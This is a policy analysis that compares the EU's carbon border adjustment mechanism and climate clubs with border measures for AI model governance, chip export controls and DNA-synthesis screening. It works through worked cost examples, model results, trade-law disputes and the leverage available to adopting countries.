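A border measure affects only those who want to sell to, or buy from, the adopting countries. Suppose a foreign mill makes 10 million tonnes of steel a year and sends 1 million to the EU. CBAM applies to that million but not to the other 9 million. This gap is a smaller problem than it appears, because the mill would have made most of that steel without any EU policy. Most of its emissions are therefore not leakage and do not cancel the cuts that European mills have made.

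With AI, the developers that a border measure doesn't reach could account for most of the danger. A state-backed developer may have enough customers at home, or no need for customers. If its model enables a catastrophe, it makes little difference that every other developer followed the rules to keep selling in Europe. The IAIO scheme's import limits would not affect such a developer, but its export limits would, because the developer still needs chips. Export limits work roughly like a tax on extracting fossil fuel, since both act on the supply instead of the sale.

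Neither side does much about weights that a developer publishes online, because there is no sale to refuse and a withdrawal order does not reach copies that people have downloaded. Adopting countries can stop their own companies from building products on a banned model, which would reduce ordinary use, but they can't easily stop a person from running it in private. Limits on chips also work less well once a model is trained, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. Trager and colleagues conclude that the rules have to apply before and during training.

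*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead proposes building the limits into the chips that run the models. Manufacturers could sell these chips in more countries, and governments could check how buyers used them. According to the paper, the main obstacle is persuading countries to adopt such chips, not the technology. Ansari's ratings suggest this is too optimistic for most methods that would have to withstand a hostile owner. Even with the technology in place, older chips would lack these limits, and publishers could release models small enough to run on them.

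An import rule would not affect a foreign buyer who orders synthetic DNA from a foreign supplier with no customers in the adopting countries. A pathogen released abroad could still spread to those countries without passing through customs, and only a rule in the supplier's own country would have stopped the order.

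## Judging whether other countries will join or retaliate

A government outside the adopting countries is likely to copy their rule if it would lose less by joining than by staying out. The EU's border charge gives other countries a reason to price carbon themselves, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. The charge has also angered trading partners, and several have filed legal complaints or demanded special treatment.

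### One exporter's carbon bill

Suppose a steel mill outside the EU makes 1 million tonnes a year and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. It sells 100,000 tonnes to the EU and the rest at home. The EU carbon price is €80 a tonne, free allocation has ended, and the mill bears the whole border charge by accepting a lower price from its importers. For simplicity, its output and emissions stay the same under every policy.

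| Carbon price at home | Paid to the EU | Paid at home on steel for the EU | Paid at home on steel for home customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €16.0 million | €0 | €0 |
| €20 | €12.0 million | €4.0 million | €36.0 million |
| €80 | €0 | €16.0 million | €144.0 million |
| €80, with free allowances for 90% of emissions | €14.4 million | €1.6 million | €14.4 million |

The steel for the EU carries €16 million of carbon costs in every row, so a home carbon price does not make it harder to sell there. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* that exporters are therefore indifferent to a home carbon tax up to the European rate. Their government, however, gains from the tax because it can collect up to €16 million that would otherwise have gone to the EU.

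The last column shows why governments still hesitate. Ideally, a government would charge only the exports, and Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024) report in *The European Union's CBAM* that some trading partners had raised this possibility. The EU has closed off this option by giving no deduction for a carbon price that covers only exports.

The €144 million is a transfer within the country, so it overstates the national cost, which is what people spend or give up to reduce emissions. Suppose the €80 price cuts the emissions from home sales by 20%, at an average cost of €40 per tonne. That costs the country €14.4 million, slightly less than the €16 million it keeps, so it gains even without counting any climate benefit. If the mill sold only 5% of its steel to the EU, the country would keep €8 million, and cutting emissions would cost it €15.2 million.

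A country can gain from a low carbon price even if it would lose from the full price. At €20 per tonne, with a 5% cut costing €10 per tonne on average, the country that exports 5% of its steel keeps €2 million in revenue and loses about €1 million. The revenue rises in proportion to the carbon price, but the cost rises roughly with the square of the price. The border charge will therefore probably lead to many low carbon prices and few high ones.

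### A tariff on everything

*Climate clubs* go further than CBAM by penalising countries for staying out, whatever they sell. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that members agree on a carbon price and put a small uniform tariff on imports from non-members, which a country can escape by joining. In his model, coalitions without penalties last only if their members do very little, but small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition that cuts emissions deeply. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology), he argues that the Kyoto Protocol failed because countries could benefit from one another's cuts without making their own.

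To see how the tariff works, suppose ten identical countries each sell €2 billion of goods a year to each of the others, and each tonne of avoided emissions is worth €8 to every country. If one country cuts 10 million tonnes at an average cost of €40 a tonne, it spends €400 million and gets back €80 million, so it would rather not cut alone. If all ten made the cut, each would spend €400 million and get back €800 million.

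Now the members put a tariff on goods from outside, and outsiders bear its full cost. A 2.5% tariff costs an outsider €50 million for each member it sells to. The table shows how many members the club needs before another country would gain by joining, ignoring any tariff revenue the newcomer would collect.

| Cut required of each member | Net cost of joining | Members needed with a 2.5% tariff | Members needed with a 5% tariff |
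|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes, at €20 on average | €60 million | 2 | 1 |
| 10 million tonnes, at €40 on average | €320 million | 7 | 4 |

A modest club can start with few members, but an ambitious one needs either a high tariff or many members at the start. Finding founding members is therefore seriously difficult, particularly if the largest economies stay outside.

Retaliation is a bigger problem. With seven members and a 2.5% tariff, an outsider loses €350 million, slightly more than the cost of joining. If it puts the same tariff on what it buys from the club, it collects €350 million in return, and its reason to join disappears. In practice neither side would recover its losses so exactly, but a club can't rely on outsiders to accept the tariff without retaliating.

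A uniform tariff is also harder to defend in law than a charge on emissions. It makes a shirtmaker pay because its government hasn't joined, and countries have promised at the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to raise most tariffs above agreed limits. Poorer countries would object that they must accept the same carbon price as rich ones or pay for refusing it. The tariff's breadth causes these problems, but it also puts more pressure on governments to join. A country that sells the EU €5 billion of goods, only a small part of them from the steel mill, would pay €16 million under CBAM and €100 million under a 2% tariff.

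### Europe with and without China

Clausing and colleagues used a model of world aluminium and steel, with data on 163 smelters and 892 steel mills, to test a CBAM-style charge. They compared a $100 carbon tax in Europe alone with the same tax in both Europe and China. Europe buys about a tenth of the world's aluminium and steel, and Europe and China together buy 60% to 70%.

| Who taxes carbon | Border charge | Fall in world emissions | Leakage rate |
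|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | No | 17.1 million tonnes | 31% |
| Europe | Yes | 18.5 million tonnes | 23% |
| Europe and China | No | 340.0 million tonnes | 10% |
| Europe and China | Yes | 333.4 million tonnes | 8% |

The leakage rates here are calculated from the emissions changes that Clausing and colleagues report. China's participation matters far more than the border charge. When both regions tax carbon, the charge slightly reduces the total cut in emissions because it raises metal prices inside the coalition, so mills there produce more.

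In the model, China has only a weak reason to join. A Chinese carbon tax would raise more than $200 billion, but Chinese producers and consumers would lose more than that, for a net loss of $19.7 billion if neither region had a border charge. If both had one, the loss would be $18.2 billion, or 7% less. Clausing and colleagues reasonably count this as encouragement to tax carbon, but most of the loss remains. China would gain only if it valued the fall in world emissions at more than $58 per tonne.

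Europe's charge alone does not reduce China's loss. If Europe had a border charge and China taxed carbon without one, China would lose $20.1 billion, because dirty metal that Europe no longer wanted would compete with Chinese mills in their own market. China reduces its loss by adopting its own border charge along with the tax. The model covers only two industries and leaves out any wish China has to avoid a dispute with Europe, so it may understate the pressure on China. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that keeping the revenue is enough to win over a large country.

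### Carbon pricing since the border charge

Smaller and more exposed countries have moved further. Mehling and colleagues argue that spreading carbon pricing may be CBAM's main achievement, because there is little evidence that leakage needed fixing. They cite media reports in which officials or industry figures mention CBAM as a reason for new carbon pricing plans in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Morocco, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine and Vietnam. They estimate that CBAM covers 0.15% to 0.6% of world emissions, while new systems in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam, together with China's expansion, could cover another 12.5%.

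That figure counts emissions that would have a price, however low, and doesn't measure how much they would fall. Officials may also blame Brussels for an unpopular policy that they wanted anyway. The European Commission counts about 80 carbon pricing instruments, covering about 28% of world emissions in 2025, but many are older than CBAM.

To separate CBAM's effect from earlier plans, an analyst can check what each country had in place before July 2021, when the Commission proposed the charge.

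| Country | What it has done | What it had before the proposal | CBAM's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Issued emissions trading rules in August 2026 | Emissions monitoring rules since 2014 | Large, since a government programme says the market must be compatible with CBAM |
| China | Extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium | A national market about to open for power stations, and plans to add industries | Some, probably on timing and the choice of sectors |
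| India | Created a carbon credit trading scheme | Tradable energy-saving certificates for heavy industry | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Will charge for carbon in imports from 2027 | Its own emissions market | Large for the border charge, none for the carbon price |
| Norway and Iceland | Will apply CBAM from January 2027 | Membership of the EU ETS | None for the carbon price |

Türkiye is the strongest example of CBAM's influence, but its carbon market has not yet charged anyone. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), a guide by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, explains that plants emitting more than 50,000 tonnes a year will have to trade allowances, while smaller ones will only have to monitor and report. A Carbon Market Board has yto decide when the pilot phase will begin and how long it will last.

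Norway and Iceland already paid the EU carbon price and their goods were exempt from the border charge, although they are sometimes counted as countries it persuaded to join. Their joining matters for enforcement because, according to The Brussels Times, goods from outside the enlarged area will face the same rules whether they enter through the EU, Norway or Iceland.

The EU published its list of recognised foreign systems in November 2026. The Commission may add others after assessing them, according to Báo Mới's *EU ban hành quy định về khấu trừ giá carbon đã trả*, a Vietnamese report on the rules. But recognition does not guarantee a deduction. Chinese exporters get no deduction for free allowances, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). Türkiye's exporters will get none until their country's system starts charging them.

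Deccan Chronicle's *UK Adds India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme To Qualifying Carbon Pricing List* (2026) reports that Britain took a similar step for India in September. Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* warns that Indian exporters must still show the carbon price they paid on each shipment. The useful measure of whether a country has joined is the carbon price its firms pay after free allowances and refunds. By that measure, fewer countries have joined than the lists suggest.

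### Complaints, threats and trade law

Some of the same countries have opposed the charge while adapting to it. In December 2023, Brazil, South Africa, India and China asked for "unilateral and coercive" trade measures such as CBAM to be put on the agenda of the UN climate summit. India said in 2024 that it intended to bring a WTO case. China has taken a milder approach at the WTO, asking for multilateral discussions of trade measures with environmental aims. In May 2025, Russia formally requested consultations with the EU, the first step in a WTO dispute.

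The United States has preferred direct pressure. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the Commission acknowledged American concerns about smaller US firms and promised to work on more flexibility in applying CBAM. It made this concession even though the model of Clausing and colleagues shows little harm to the United States. In that model, the European charge lowers metal prices outside Europe, American consumers gain $114 million, and American producers lose very little. Because the United States has no national carbon price for importers to deduct, its exporters can't reduce the charge as Turkish exporters eventually could. Members of Congress have proposed an American border charge of their own.

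WTO rules forbid a country from treating similar goods from different members differently, or treating imports worse than similar domestic goods. CBAM treats steel from two countries differently if their mills emit different amounts or paid different carbon prices, and it exempts countries in the EU ETS. The EU can argue that everyone pays the same price per tonne of emissions, and that the deduction for free allowances keeps importers from paying more than European mills do. If a tribunal disagreed, the EU could still rely on an exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, but it would have to show that it was not discriminating arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions.

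The most relevant precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected that the United States had in effect required other countries to copy its programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective foreign programmes, and it won the follow-up case in 2001.

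CBAM is vulnerable on this point because it gives credit only for explicit carbon prices. If a government requires its steelmakers to install cleaner furnaces, their border charge falls because they emit less, but they get no deduction for the cost of complying. The Commission says other policies are conceptually difficult to compare with a carbon price. Mehling and colleagues cite critics who consider this unfair to countries that can't easily adopt a carbon price, and legal scholars who doubt that the EU can avoid breaching its trade obligations.

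A rebate for EU exporters would be more open to legal challenge. Trade rules allow a country to refund sales taxes on exported goods. But the cost of an emissions allowance may count as an ordinary production cost, and refunding it could then be an illegal export subsidy, though no tribunal has settled the question.

A ruling might not settle much either. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the loser of a case can block the outcome by appealing. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeal procedure, but Russia, India and the United States have not. Retaliation through tariffs is therefore the greater danger for the EU, and countries with large markets are best placed to use it.

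### The burden on poorer exporters

The objection that CBAM hurts poor countries is partly right. Clausing and colleagues found that aluminium and steel plants in poorer countries don't emit more per tonne on average than those in richer ones. In their model, CBAM costs producers outside Europe about the same at every income level. Indian producers lose $79 million a year, but Indian metal buyers gain as much from lower prices.

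Averages can hide a country's heavy dependence on one plant. The World Bank's exposure index compares the value of a country's covered exports to the EU with the size of its whole economy and accounts for the exports' carbon intensity. Zimbabwe, Ukraine, Georgia, Mozambique and India are the most exposed on this index. The model also leaves out paperwork. A small producer pays about as much for a verifier's visit as a large one, and Mehling and colleagues warned in 2024 of a shortage of accredited verifiers.

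Returning the revenue to the affected countries would answer some of these complaints, but the EU proposed using it for running costs and repaying its pandemic debt. A cheaper remedy is to simplify the data required. In the model by Clausing and colleagues, charging imports according to their country's average emissions cut world emissions by 19.5 million tonnes, slightly more than charging according to each plant's emissions. The country average was less precise, but this was offset because firms gained less from swapping which steel they sent to Europe. However, a clean mill in a country with dirty ones would lose its advantage, and a poor country that had built one modern plant might suffer most.

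### Leverage over compute and DNA synthesis

No AI control gives foreign governments revenue comparable to the €16 million in the steel example. Testing a model costs money and raises none unless the government charges a fee. The nearest equivalent is control over the inspection. If the adopting countries accept another government's tests, developers in that country can show their secrets to their own regulator instead of a foreign one. Governments that distrust foreign inspectors, as the Chinese and American governments both might, could value this more than revenue.

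A penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends it. CBAM meets this condition, because the charge falls with each euro of carbon price paid abroad. American chip controls on China do not, because they aim to hold back a rival and China can't lift them by adopting safety rules. They give China a reason to build its own chips but no reason to regulate its developers. A government that wanted to use chips as leverage would have to say which rules a country must adopt to buy more of them, and then keep its word. This would be hard for the US government, because many people in Washington want the controls regardless of what China does about safety.

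Chip supply is still the strongest leverage the adopting countries could have, because a few American and Taiwanese companies supply most of the world. This leverage works best on countries that have no chip industry and want large data centres, such as the Gulf states. It will weaken as other producers catch up, so a promise of access to chips is worth more now than it will be in ten years.

Market access has the opposite pattern. It works on developers who need foreign customers, but a country could lose far more from a cap on training than it would gain in profits from those customers. If a government believes that a more capable model would bring it a military advantage, no plausible tariff or sales ban will change its mind. As in the illustration of the ten countries, a club that asks more of its members needs a larger penalty.

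DNA synthesis is much more promising because joining costs little. Suppose a country's suppliers sell 1 million orders a year at $140 each, make a profit of $28 per order, and could screen each order for $2.50. A law requiring them to screen every order would cost them $2.5 million a year. If the adopting countries bought over 9% of those orders and refused DNA from countries without such a law, the suppliers would lose more than $2.5 million a year in profit.

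Countries also gain from screening their own orders. A tonne of carbon dioxide does almost all its damage outside the country that emits it, but an attack or accident with a pathogen is likely to hurt the country where it happens before any other. RAND's favourable estimate for an EU mandate counts only benefits to the EU, and it would stay favourable unless its doubtful assumptions were very wrong. Free-riding is therefore a smaller obstacle than for carbon. Governments have been slow mainly because screening is a minor issue for them, and a border rule could make it a higher priority.

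The American position differs sharply between the two inputs. The federal government is now among the leading adopters of controls on synthesis, with rules tied to research grants that foreign suppliers want a share of. It has revoked the earlier reporting duties on compute and asks developers for voluntary access to their models. Without American chips and companies, a coalition on compute would have only access to its own customers as leverage.

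An EU rule that kept out uncertified AI models would also fall mainly on American developers, whereas CBAM falls most heavily on countries with less power to retaliate, such as Türkiye, Ukraine and India. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. Retaliation against a rule on AI models is therefore more likely than CBAM's record would suggest, and European governments will probably soften the rule before they face it.

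The 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China matter because neither country can easily force the other to join an agreement. Both have large home markets, and the United States already withholds its best chips from China. An agreement to limit training would have to rest on each side's fear of what unlimited training might do and its ability to check what the other is doing. The talks could produce such an agreement, but they don't commit either government to one, so they are weak evidence that a cap is coming. A shared rule on synthesis screening is a more realistic early result. China has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA, neither government wants terrorists to buy from them, and neither would give up a military advantage by checking orders.
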